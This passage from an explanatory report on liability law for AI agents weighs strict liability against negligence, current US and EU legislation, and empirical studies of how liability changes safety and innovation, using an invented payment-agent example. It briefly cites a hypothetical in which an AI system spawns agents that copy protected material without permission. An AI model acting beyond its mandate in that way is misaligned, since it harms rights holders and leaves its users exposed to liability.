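Herbosch does see a problem when much of an AI system's benefit goes to people other than the firm that uses it. Suppose each of the 200,000 extra payments in the invented example were worth 5 cents to the firm and another 8 cents to the supplier, who gets paid sooner. The total benefit of 13 cents per payment would exceed the expected harm of 10.5 cents. The firm would make the payments under negligence, but under strict liability it would refuse unless suppliers paid it to make them.

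The article covers only "weak" AI built for specific tasks, so its conclusion may not apply to general-purpose agents.

Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, argues that AI activities differ too much from one another for strict liability to apply to all AI harms. An AI treadmill, for example, is less dangerous than an AI demolition robot. But a strictly liable firm pays in proportion to the harm it causes, so the treadmill maker would already owe less than the robot maker. The objection is stronger against rules that impose fixed costs, such as a minimum insurance policy.

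Henderson also argues that negligence and product liability have long handled new technology, and would leave potential catastrophes to legislation written for particular fields. Relying on existing law in this way works best where victims can get evidence. If a deployer had to keep logs and hand them over, negligence might lead it to adopt the 5% check in the payment example without strict liability, though it would still make too many payments.

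### Does strict liability for AI favor more dangerous human workers?

Henderson's remaining objection is that no current theory of tort law (the law of compensation for wrongs) justifies one rule for AI and another for people. Separate rules could also lead a firm to keep using people for work that AI would do more safely, if it has to pay for all the harm its AI causes but only part of the harm its employees cause.

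Suppose, in the invented payment example, that a clerk who makes payments by hand causes $1 of harm per payment, twice as much as the unreviewed agent. The firm pays for all of the agent's harm (50 cents) but only 10% of the clerk's (10 cents), so the agent costs it 40 cents more per payment in damages. The firm will choose the more dangerous clerk only if automation saves less than 40 cents per payment in wages and other costs. At $45 an hour, a clerk who takes three minutes per payment costs $2.25, so the firm would still choose the agent.

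The result changes, and the objection is correct, when a task is short and the possible harm is large. Suppose another task causes $100 of expected harm when a person does it and $50 when an AI system does it, and using the AI system saves $30 in labor. The firm would pay $50 in damages for the AI system but only $10 for the person. It would keep the person, because the $40 it saves in damages exceeds the $30 in labor savings it gives up. Society would lose $80, of which $50 is extra harm and $30 is labor.

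The best response is to apply the same rule to people and AI systems that do the same dangerous task. Shavell's argument for strict liability doesn't depend on who or what performs the activity. If a legislature wants strict liability only for AI, it could start with tasks where the labor savings far exceed the expected harm, as in the payment example.

### Bills and current law

The AI LEAD Act, which senators introduced in 2025, follows the product liability approach. The text on the Senate Judiciary Committee's website classifies an AI system as a product. Under the version on Congress.wiki, a victim making a design claim has to prove that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and that the product wasn't reasonably safe without that alternative. The bill makes an exception for manifestly unreasonable designs.

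A plaintiff who must show an alternative design can point to a bounded version of the agent. A supplier who lost money, for example, could argue that the developer should have built the agent to hold its riskiest payments for approval. The judge or jury would then make much the same comparison as under the Hand rule, $37,500 against $240,000. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill goes further and lists human control mechanisms among the factors for deciding whether a model is defective. But the institute's ARCH Act, which imposes strict liability for catastrophes, gives no credit for human approval.

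The AI LEAD Act places liability mainly on developers. *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, by the law firm Leake Andersson, explains that a deployer may be held liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, and can then try to recover the developer's share.

The SAFE AI Act seems closer to strict liability. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the discussion draft would make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. On this description, a victim wouldn't have to show that the developer was careless. The statute would need to specify whose intention counts, since an agent may do what its user wants but its developer didn't intend. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety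 Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the proposal as a floor for state law, so states could adopt stronger protections.

If the developer were liable, it would pass the cost on to the invented payment firm through the agent's price, perhaps by adding 50 cents per payment, the average harm without review. That would discourage payments of little value, but the firm would gain nothing by reviewing the risky ones. To give it a reason to review them, the developer would have to charge 24 cents less per payment to firms that check the riskiest 5% of payments, and find a way to confirm that they do.

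Other members of Congress have similar plans. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that a bipartisan group of senators wants civil and criminal liability for both makers and users of advanced models.

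In England and Wales, claims for harm caused by AI still start from existing law. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published a statement in July 2026 on how that law applies. The statement is not binding, but courts may find it persuasive. An AI system is not a legal person in English law, so a victim has to claim against the people or firms behind it. If the invented agent sent a London supplier's money to a stranger, the supplier might still be entitled to payment under a contract. Without such a contract, it would usually have to prove negligence, including that better checks would probably have stopped the transfer.

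## Checking the estimate against past changes in liability

In the invented payment example, a firm that has to pay for all the harm its agent causes starts reviewing its riskiest payments, and yearly harm falls from $500,000 to $260,000, or 48%. The estimate assumes that the firm knows its risks, does the arithmetic and acts on the result. Economists have measured how real firms, doctors and drivers responded when a new law or a wave of lawsuits changed what they could owe. Most of the measured effects on safety are much smaller than 48%, and some studies found no effect.

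A manufacturer that faces more liability can make its product safer, stop selling it, or invest less in new products. One law can cause all three responses, so a study that counts only accidents or only patents may miss much of the law's effect.

### Doctors and drivers

Many US states cap the damages that malpractice victims can receive for pain and suffering. *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that preventable adverse events in hospitals became more common after states adopted such caps. *The California Malpractice Cap on Noneconomic Losses* (Needleman, 2022) gives figures from a 2020 draft of that study. The draft used hospital records from 31 states between 1999 and 2010, and compared five states that adopted caps with states that did not change their malpractice rules. After the caps, payouts per physician fell by 31% and adverse events rose by 16%.

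Most other studies of malpractice reform find smaller effects. Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, reviewed more than 100 pieces of evidence, with funding from a hospital association, and concluded that these caps generally don't make patients worse off. Many of the results behind that conclusion are null, which can mean either that nothing changed or that the study was too imprecise to detect a change. Needleman, who favors raising or removing California's cap, makes the same criticism of an earlier review, and notes that the estimates pointed toward worse care in all but one of that review's studies of tort reform. In Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, a commentary on Zabinski and Black's draft calls the evidence on whether tort law deters "maddeningly inconclusive".

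The wording of the legal standard may matter more than the size of the damages. *Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality* (Frakes and Jena, 2016) found signs that treatment improved when states began to hold doctors to a higher standard of care, but found no decline in quality after states capped damages. A doctor can follow a new standard without estimating the chance of a lawsuit. By the same reasoning, a clear duty to check high-risk payments might change the behavior of more firms than higher damages would. However, one study of doctors is weak evidence for that.

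Drivers also seem to respond to liability. Under no-fault car insurance, each driver's own insurer pays for that driver's injuries, and the law limits lawsuits against whoever caused the crash. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, used data from all US states for 1970–1998 and estimated that limiting lawsuits raised road deaths by about 6%. Most no-fault states had made insurance compulsory when they adopted no-fault, so they were compared with states that required insurance but still let victims sue. Of five earlier US studies the paper cites, two found an increase, two found no significant effect and one found a decrease.

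They also found that insurance makes drivers less careful. When the share of uninsured drivers fell by one percentage point because of compulsory insurance, road deaths rose by about 2%. A legislature that requires insurance for AI agents could face the same problem if premiums don't reflect how carefully each firm uses them.

Drivers have a strong reason to be careful whatever the law says, because they risk their own lives in a crash. A firm whose agent sends other people's money to the wrong account has less at stake, so it may respond more to liability than drivers do.

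### Small aircraft

Until 1994, crash victims in the United States could sue the maker of a small plane even if the plane was decades old. That year, the General Aviation Revitalization Act exempted makers from product liability claims over small planes more than 18 years old. Around two-thirds of the fleet had already reached that age.

Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, followed a sample of 20,000 planes from 1982 to 2003 and compared those that had lost liability coverage with younger planes. They estimated that the exemption reduced the yearly chance of an accident by about 11%, from a base of 0.74%. Planes that turned 18 in later years showed almost the same drop. The estimate in the published version is 13.6%, according to Tabarrok's 2013 Marginal Revolution blog post, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*.

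This result doesn't show whether liability leads manufacturers to design safer planes, although at first sight it suggests that liability makes flying more dangerous. A manufacturer cannot redesign a plane it sold 18 years ago, so the study measures only how owners and pilots reacted. Once they could no longer sue the maker, they flew far less at night and were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans.

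It does show that making one party pay can make another less careful. A firm that uses an AI agent to make payments might likewise stop requiring human approval if the agent's developer alone were liable and charged the firm the same price whether or not a person reviewed the payments.

Manufacturers of small planes responded to liability partly by leaving the market. Nelson and Drews (2008) report in *Strict Product Liability and Safety* that the industry's liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986 and that this reduced sales of new planes by 90%. Owners kept flying old planes, and the aging fleet raised the accident rate by 25–35% during 1981–2000. Higher prices also led some buyers to homebuilt planes, which crash more often. The United States had two recessions in the early 1980s, so liability may not explain the whole fall in sales. But Cessna and Beech, which had left the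 business over liability, started making small planes again soon after the 1994 act.

Something similar could happen with AI agents. If liability made agents from large developers much more expensive, some firms would keep their old software, and others would build their own agents from free models and tools. A homemade agent could have fewer limits than a large developer's agent, and its builder might not have the money to pay damages.

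### Medical devices

Medical device makers have both delayed new products and made them safer. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) studied 45 leading device firms from 1995 to 2020. It compared each firm's applications to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in a product category before, during and after mass lawsuits. While a firm was being sued, it was about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new device in that category. Other firms in the category cut back about half as much. Applications recovered after the litigation ended, but that took about seven years on average. The firms did not cut back in other categories, and their patenting did not slow.

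The devices that firms introduced during and after the lawsuits seem to have been safer. Deaths and injuries made up a smaller share of the problems reported with them, and the total number of reports also fell. Nobody knows how often doctors used each device, so Galasso and Luo could not calculate the risk per patient. They found that firms filed more safety-related patents during litigation, but this effect disappeared once the cases ended.

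Lawsuits also depended on what the public could find out. For two decades the FDA let manufacturers file some reports of device problems in a database hidden from the public. Public reports made litigation more likely, but additional reports in the hidden database did not. The share of harm that an AI developer pays for may likewise depend as much on whether victims can see incident records as on the liability set by statute.

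The worst damage to innovation came when victims sued suppliers. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont, which had sold it a polymer. Silicone suppliers faced similar suits over breast implants. Large suppliers then stopped selling materials to implant makers in general, because these sales were a small part of their revenue and exposed them to large damages. In *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2019) compared patents for implants other than jaw and breast implants with patents for other medical devices. The implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others, but the suppliers' own polymer patents did not fall.

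In 1998 Congress exempted material suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants, and implant patenting recovered gradually after four or five years. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the lost devices at no less than $4.1 billion a year. Their figure does not subtract any benefit from fewer implant failures.

They mention that this could happen again in AI, because start-ups may go bankrupt and leave a large supplier to pay. Nearly all the prominent agents that Staufer and colleagues documented depend on three model families, so one developer's withdrawal could affect many products. But DuPont could do little to make a jaw implant safer, whereas a model developer can train its model differently or restrict what it does. Agents are also a large part of what AI developers sell, so developers are unlikely to abandon the whole market. They might refuse particular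 uses, such as payments or medical advice, where the revenue is small and the damages could be high.

### Does liability reduce innovation?

Moderate liability seems to be associated with more research spending. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, Viscusi and Moore (1993) estimated that liability raised manufacturers' research spending relative to firm size by 15% at the average liability cost in their sample, but that very high liability costs reduced it. They compared different firms rather than the same firms before and after a legal change. Firms with complicated products might spend more on both lawsuits and research, in which case liability would explain less of the increase.

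Holding a product's users liable can also encourage invention. In a 2017 study that Galasso and Luo summarize in their later papers, medical device patents declined in states that reduced doctors' liability. Their explanation is that doctors who fear lawsuits want devices that make injuries less likely. Deployers who have to pay for their AI agents' mistakes may similarly want software that identifies risky payments or helps a clerk check them faster.

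Safer design is the response most likely to favor bounded AI, although a developer might choose a more accurate model or an automated check instead of human approval. Withdrawal favors bounded AI only if the developer keeps selling a bounded version, for example by dropping an agent that pays without asking but keeping one that asks first. If the developer leaves the payments business, customers lose both. Less innovation would also reduce the supply of both kinds of agent and slow the development of tools that make human approval cheaper.

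### The uneasy case for product liability

Liability may not be worth its cost even where it makes products safer. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued that the threat of lawsuits may often add little to the safety of widely sold products, because customers avoid products with bad safety records and regulators set minimum standards. They cited studies of small aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine that had not found that product liability improved safety. They also pointed out that health and disability insurance already compensates many victims, and that the legal system spends roughly a dollar for every dollar a victim receives.

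John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010) that a few studies of a few products could not support such a broad conclusion. In their view, Polinsky and Shavell also left out much of what tort law is for. It lets an injured person hold a firm responsible for a wrong, which neither an insurance payment nor a fine does.

Polinsky and Shavell's argument is weaker for AI agents than for cars. Market pressure works best when the victim is a customer, but an agent can hurt people who never chose it, like the person who lost a place in the Australian fitness class. US regulation of frontier AI is also much less developed than regulation of aircraft or vaccines. Their point about legal costs remains serious, as shown by the invented payment example, where the table assumes that each dollar of damages brings a dollar of legal costs.

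| Share of harm paid (all figures invented) | Riskiest 5% reviewed? | Harm | Review cost | Legal costs | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No | $500,000 | $0 | $50,000 | $550,000 |
| 20% | Yes | $260,000 | $37,500 | $52,000 | $349,500 |
| 60% | Yes | $260,000 | $37,500 | $156,000 | $453,500 |
| 100% | Yes | $260,000 | $37,500 | $260,000 | $557,500 |

In this example, making the firm pay for all the harm leaves society $7,500 worse off than doing nothing, because the legal costs exceed the gain from safer payments. Raising the firm's share to 20% leads to the same review and leaves society about $200,000 better off than doing nothing. If the firm didn't respond at all, full liability would add $450,000 in legal costs without preventing any harm.

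A dollar of legal costs per dollar of damages is probably too high for misdirected payments, because a bank record shows how much went missing and strict liability doesn't require proof that the firm was careless. If legal costs were 20 cents per dollar of damages, full liability would leave society $160,500 better off than doing nothing. It would also discourage payments that aren't worth their risk, a benefit the table leaves out. Anyone proposing strict liability should therefore estimate the cost of handling a claim and consider a cheap claims process for small losses.

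### How far the evidence applies to AI agents

An AI developer can change its product much faster than a maker of planes or implants can. It can add a payment limit this week and every customer will have it next week, while a device maker may need new trials and the regulator's approval. Liability should therefore lead to redesign more often in AI, and to long delays less often.

A developer can remove a limit as quickly as it can add one. Galasso and Luo found that safety patents returned to their earlier level after litigation, and a software firm can also undo the safety improvements it has already made. To learn whether a rule works, an analyst should check the product's default settings a year or two after a lawsuit, not only in the first month.

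Fear of litigation can also delay a safety update. Galasso and Luo note that lawyers advise device makers to be careful about redesigning a product during a lawsuit, since the victim may use the change as evidence that the original was defective. US states differ on whether courts admit such evidence. A legislature that wants developers to add approval steps quickly could bar victims from using those steps as proof that the earlier version was defective.

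Another difference is that business software is commonly sold on terms that exclude many kinds of loss and cap liability for the rest, often at about what the customer paid in fees. Patients usually can't sign away a malpractice claim in advance, and Helland and Tabarrok note that warranties and contracts on an 18-year-old plane have typically expired. The evidence on malpractice and planes therefore comes from settings where private terms couldn't cancel the legal change. If an AI liability law lets developers disclaim damages, customers may recover little more than they do now. A supplier who never agreed to those terms could still sue, so the findings apply best to harm to people who have no contract with the developer and to liability that a contract can't waive.

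A larger legal change could also have a larger effect. Malpractice payouts fell by about a third, whereas the invented firm's share of harm rises tenfold, from 10% to 100%. Aircraft makers' liability did change on that scale, but the two aircraft studies measured pilot behavior and how the fleet aged, not whether manufacturers designed safer planes. A cautious analyst would treat the 48% reduction as what a well-informed firm could achieve and also test a much weaker response. If only one such firm in three began to review its riskiest payments, total harm would fall by 16%.

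### Chatbot makers after lawsuits

Makers of AI chatbots have changed their products after lawsuits over harm to minors. In October 2024, a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, a service for chatting with fictional characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The company announced new safety features within days. A year later, it said it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats but let them keep using more structured features, such as making videos and stories. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI over their son's suicide, and OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month later.

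OpenAI's parental controls are a design change, while Character.AI's decision was a partial withdrawal that left teenagers with a more bounded product. Neither shows what liability alone would have achieved, because the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into both companies and five others in September 2025, and California passed a law on companion chatbots the following month. Publicity alone can also lead a company to change its product. Meta tightened its chatbots' rules for teenagers in August 2025 after Reuters reported that internal guidelines had allowed romantic conversations with children.

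No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have separated these causes. Doing so is hard because there are few large chatbot makers and they all faced the same news. The companies also usually change their products for the whole country at once, so researchers can't compare states the way they did for malpractice and car insurance.

Court rulings may offer a better test than lawsuits, since a ruling can change what firms expect to pay without revealing a new death. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of the claims in the Florida case to proceed, including product liability claims. A researcher could check whether makers of similar chatbots added safeguards soon after that decision, and whether they made no such changes to products the ruling didn't affect.

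## Making the cost reach someone who can pay

The estimates so far assume that a firm pays the damages it owes. Firms often pay less because they have too little money, each loss is too small to justify a lawsuit, or nobody can prove which firm caused the harm. When a firm pays for a smaller share of the harm, it has less reason to keep limits on its AI systems.

### Firms that cannot pay

A firm is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages it may owe. Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $2 billion loss. The expected harm is $2 million a year. A firm with $50 million in assets can lose no more than that, so its expected cost is $50,000 a year, or 2.5% of the expected harm. A safeguard that halved the risk would be worth $1 million a year to society but only $25,000 to the firm.

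*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that such a firm may take on activities that aren't worth their risk and take too little care with them. It also has little reason to buy liability insurance. Full cover would cost the invented firm at least $2 million a year, and 97.5% of that would pay for losses that victims would otherwise bear.

Shavell found that the lack of care is worse under strict liability than under negligence. If the safeguard counts as due care, a firm that buys it owes nothing under negligence and saves the whole $50,000, but under strict liability it saves only $25,000. The firm would therefore buy a $40,000 safeguard under negligence but not under strict liability.

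The same thing can happen in the invented payment example if the firm has only $60,000 to lose and must pay for all the harm its agent causes. It would owe about $500,000 a year without review, or $260,000 if it reviewed the riskiest 5% of payments. It would go bankrupt either way, so it gains nothing from review. Under negligence, spending $37,500 on review would let it keep the other $22,500. Strict liability is therefore a poor choice for small deployers unless the rule also ensures they have enough money at stake.

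### Minimum assets and liability for other firms

A legislature could require firms to hold minimum assets before they run a dangerous system. Shavell's *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) found that this keeps out the firms with the least reason to be careful, but also some whose work is worth the risk. If the minimum were $2 billion in the invented case, a firm with $50 million could not run the system even if the work were worth $10 million a year and caused only $2 million of expected harm. In Shavell's model, the best minimum is always lower than the possible harm. Compulsory insurance would let the firm pay for the risk each year without owning $2 billion.

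Shavell adds that these requirements tend to be undesirable when the victims are the firm's own customers, who can consider the risk before they buy. The case for them is stronger when an agent harms outsiders.

The law can also make another party pay, such as a parent company, a client, a lender or a supplier. This reduces risk if that party has assets and can control what the firm using the AI does. A parent company can order its subsidiary to turn human approval back on. A lender may not know how the borrower uses its AI agent, and may simply charge more interest, which leaves the borrower with less to lose.

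A developer that hosts its model on its own servers is better placed than a lender because it can monitor and restrict use. But suppliers may leave the market, as DuPont and others did when victims of failed implants sued them. Direct safety regulation doesn't depend on a firm's assets, so it can still work when a possible loss is larger than any of these firms could pay. Its weakness, as Shavell notes, is that a firm that obeys the regulations may still do too much of the regulated activity, as it may under a negligence rule.

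### Losses too small to sue over

A rich firm can also avoid paying if nobody sues it. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* separates this problem from insolvency, because earlier work had used the same terms for both. The distinction affects the choice of remedy. If one victim in ten sues, a court could restore the firm's incentive to take care by awarding ten times the loss, but a larger award has no effect on a firm that is already bankrupt.

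Suppose a billing agent overcharges two million people by $3 each. The total harm is $6 million, but nobody will go to court over $3. People who fall ill may not even know they have a claim. Hiller studied asbestos lawsuits against the Johns-Manville Corporation. The diseases took years to appear, affected only some of the people exposed, and could have other causes. Because of this, and because the victims were widely scattered, companies like Johns-Manville could postpone liability and sometimes escape it. An AI system that gave slightly worse medical advice to millions of people could cause harm that is just as hard to trace.

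A class action combines many small claims in one lawsuit, so the victims share the cost of proving them. Lawyers may take a large part of the money. Shavell cites a 2002 survey of the US tort system in which victims received 42% of what defendants paid. But a firm's incentive depends on what it pays, so a class action can deter overcharging even if each victim gets very little. Many consumer contracts, however, try to block class actions by requiring individual arbitration.

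A regulator or state attorney general can instead seek a penalty for the whole $6 million without waiting for victims to come forward. If enforcers catch only one such case in five, the penalty would have to be $30 million to give firms the full incentive to prevent the harm. Public enforcement also depends on budgets and political priorities.

### When several firms contributed

Suppose an AI model misreads a bill and pays the wrong company. The integrator, which built the model into a payment product, left out a spending limit. The deployer switched off human approval, and an employee gave the model a vague instruction. The unpaid supplier can show that the money is missing, but not which mistake caused the loss.

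Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, give an example in which a user asks an AI system for a report on market trends. The system creates other agents, which copy protected material without permission. The user asked for nothing illegal, the developer can argue that it sold a general-purpose tool, and nobody can sue the AI itself. Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts map the causal links among the people, firms and systems involved, and treat a system's safety features as evidence of how careful the people behind it were.

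Even under joint and several liability, the supplier generally has to prove that the firm it sues contributed to the loss.

Courts have occasionally dropped the requirement that a plaintiff identify which company caused the harm. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the plaintiff attributed her cancer to DES, a drug her mother took during pregnancy, but could not identify which company had made it. The California Supreme Court let her sue makers that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it could not have made the drug her mother took.

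Market-share liability suits AI less well than DES, because every company made DES to the same formula, while one AI model may be much safer than another. Suppose two developers each have half the market, and one's model causes four times as much harm as the other's. The safer developer causes 20% of the harm but pays for 50%. If it prevents another $1 million of harm, it saves only $500,000. Market-share liability is still better than no liability, but it weakens the reward for safer design.

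Mandatory logs could supply the missing evidence by recording what the model proposed, which limits were active and whether anyone approved the payment. In the invented payment example, suppose logs cost 1 cent per payment, or $10,000 a year, and help enough victims to raise the share of harm the firm pays for from 10% to 20%. The firm would then review the riskiest 5% of payments. Society would gain $192,500 a year after the costs of review and logging, but before legal costs. Logs can expose private information, so the rule should limit what firms record and how long they keep it.

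A legislature could also reverse the burden of proof, so that a firm must prove it did not cause the harm. This gives firms a strong reason to keep good records, but some will pay for harm they didn't cause because they can't prove otherwise. A narrower rule would shift the burden only when a firm has lost or withheld logs it had a duty to keep.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, objects to special rules for any new technology because they quickly become outdated and favor the large companies that help shape them. This objection applies to a statute that prescribes a particular log format, but it is weaker against rules of evidence that cover every product, the approach the EU has taken.

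### The EU's Product Liability Directive

Directive 2024/2853 replaces EU rules from 1985 and applies to products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026. Manufacturers are liable for harm caused by defective products even if they were careful. Software, including AI systems and cloud services, now counts as a product.

*EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) explains that manufacturers remain responsible after the sale for defects that arise while they still control the product, such as a missing security update. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) adds that a substantial modification or update may bring an older product under the new rules. That could soon include many AI products, since developers update them often.

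The directive makes defects and causation easier to prove:

- **Disclosure:** if a victim presents a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. It can also require the manufacturer to present that evidence in an understandable form, which would help a victim faced with millions of lines of logs.
- **Defect:** the court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctions in foreseeable use.
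- **Causation:** if the product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
- **Technical complexity:** if proof is still excessively difficult after disclosure, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely.

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. In most countries, though not under Finland's draft law, it can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defense could be valuable to AI developers, whose models sometimes behave in ways nobody predicted.

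The directive also widens the group of firms that may have to pay. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) lists importers, suppliers, fulfillment companies and online platforms as potentially liable under certain conditions. This helps most when the manufacturer is outside the EU. A firm that substantially modifies someone else's product can also become liable as its manufacturer, which is much like the rule suggested earlier for firms that remove an agent's limits.

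However, the directive changes almost nothing in the invented payment example. It compensates people, not companies, for injury, property damage and loss of private data. It does not cover lost money, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out. The payment firm probably isn't a manufacturer either. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) concludes that using AI internally doesn't make a business one. The EU's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) still allows claims under national contract and fault law, so an unpaid supplier would have to rely on those.

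EU countries must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many seem likely to be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) surveyed all 27 in late summer. The table updates its findings for Germany, which published its law on 27 October. Other countries may also have made progress since the survey.

| Progress | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania |
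| Draft law by late summer | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps by late summer | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress by late summer | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Austria has since published a draft, but Januschewsky found no government bill in parliament as of 4 December. Sweden's proposed law would take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Swedish parliament's notice *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (Sveriges riksdag, 2026). If a country is late, victims generally can't sue a private company under the directive itself.

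### What the AI Liability Directive would have added

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have made negligence claims easier to prove without introducing strict liability. Unlike the product directive, it would have helped companies as well as individuals bring claims, applied to deployers as well as developers, and covered any loss that national law compensates, including financial loss.

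Courts could have ordered firms to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. A victim would still have had to prove that the firm broke a duty of care and that the AI system's output caused the loss. The court could then have presumed that the firm's fault influenced the output, if this was reasonably likely. For systems that were not high-risk, the court could have presumed this only if it considered the link between the fault and the output excessively difficult to prove.

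An unpaid supplier in the payment example could have used this presumption against a deployer that carelessly skipped its review of risky payments. Even if reviewers caught only 40% of harmful errors, the deployer would have had to show that review would not have stopped the payment.

The proposal may return in some form. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers are divided over reviving AI liability rules. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps left by the proposal's withdrawal and the case for a new approach.

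### Does liability push risky work toward small firms?

A large firm can reduce its liability by paying a smaller one to do its most dangerous work. The invented system discussed earlier has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $2 billion loss. A firm with $10 billion in assets could cover that loss, so its expected cost is $2 million a year. If a contractor with $50 million in assets ran the system less carefully and doubled the risk, society's expected loss would rise to $4 million a year. But the contractor can lose only its $50 million, so its own expected cost would be $100,000 a year. It could therefore charge up to $1.9 million a year less for the more dangerous service.

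Some evidence suggests that this has happened in other industries. *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) examines the entry of small firms into the US economy between 1967 and 1980. It argues that firms had an incentive to split off work that exposed employees to serious risks, because disease could appear long after exposure and lead to very large claims. It also links changes in liability rules to substantial changes in how many small corporations entered risky sectors. But small firms could also have entered for ordinary market reasons, so their entry alone doesn't prove that larger firms were trying to avoid damages.

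*Accidents Waiting to Happen* compared toxic releases across US states with different liability laws. Once it accounted for the possibility that pollution also influences which states adopt strict liability, it found that strict liability made releases less frequent and less severe. Small firms may have specialized in riskier processes, although their number did not necessarily grow. Strict liability can therefore reduce total harm even if some of the remaining risk moves to firms that can't pay for the damage.

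Small AI firms may have less time to escape claims than firms that handled asbestos, because a supplier usually notices a missing payment within weeks, while asbestos diseases took years to appear. But starting an AI business is much easier than building a chemical plant. A small deployer can download an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has released for others to run, and give it access to payments without a large developer's permission.

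Moving work to small firms may also make safety more expensive. *The Judgement Proof Opportunity* finds that the effect of liability on social welfare can depend on economies of scale in accident prevention. A large AI developer can test a safeguard once and provide it to every customer, while small firms running their own agents would each have to build and test one. Human review has smaller economies of scale, because a person has to check each payment.

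Making the client liable for its contractor's harm would remove the contractor's $1.9 million price advantage. The client would then have a reason to hire a safer contractor or to write a human approval requirement into the contract.

This doesn't work for a small firm that runs an open-weight agent for its own business, because there is no client to sue. The model's developer may be able to pay, but it can't monitor the agent or switch it off. The EU's product directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Making developers liable for open-weight models would give them a reason to test, before release, how easily others could misuse or modify a model, but it could also lead them to stop releasing models that are mostly used safely.

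## Requiring insurance and predicting what it will cost

Compulsory insurance makes even a firm with few assets pay for its risks through a yearly premium. This favors bounded AI to the extent that insurers charge less for systems with limits.

To set a premium, an insurer starts with expected claims, the average amount it would pay out in a year. It then adds a loading for administration, uncertainty, and the capital it must hold in case of an unusually bad year. Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers typically aim to pay out 40–60% of premiums in claims, which means a loading of 67–150% of expected claims.

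### Adding insurance to the payment example

Suppose the invented payment firm is strictly liable for all the harm its agent causes, must insure against all of it, and pays a fairly low loading of 40%.

| Payments reviewed (all figures invented) | Expected claims | Premium | Review cost | Firm's total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $500,000 | $700,000 | $0 | $700,000 |
| Riskiest 5% | $260,000 | $364,000 | $37,500 | $401,500 |
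| All | $200,000 | $280,000 | $750,000 | $1,030,000 |

Checking the riskiest 5% lowers the premium by $336,000. Without insurance, the same check would save the firm $240,000 in damages, so insurance adds $96,000 to the incentive to check. This assumes that the whole loading shrinks in proportion to expected claims. If half of the original $200,000 loading covered fixed costs, the premium would fall by only $288,000.

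Compulsory insurance doesn't replace liability. If the firm still paid for only 10% of the harm, its premium would be $70,000 without review and $36,400 with it. The $33,600 saving would fall just short of the $37,500 cost of review, so the firm would leave its agent unsupervised.

Insurance also adds a cost for firms that could pay their own claims. A strictly liable firm that checks its riskiest payments expects to spend $297,500 a year without insurance and $401,500 with it. A legislature could exempt firms with enough assets from insuring losses of this size.

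### Moral hazard and the terms of a policy

People and firms may take less care when an insurer pays for their mistakes, a problem called moral hazard. If the invented firm pays its insurer $700,000 whether or not it reviews anything, it saves nothing by reviewing. Yearly harm then stays at $500,000, whereas strict liability without insurance would have reduced it to $260,000. An insurance mandate with badly set premiums can therefore cancel the benefit of strict liability.

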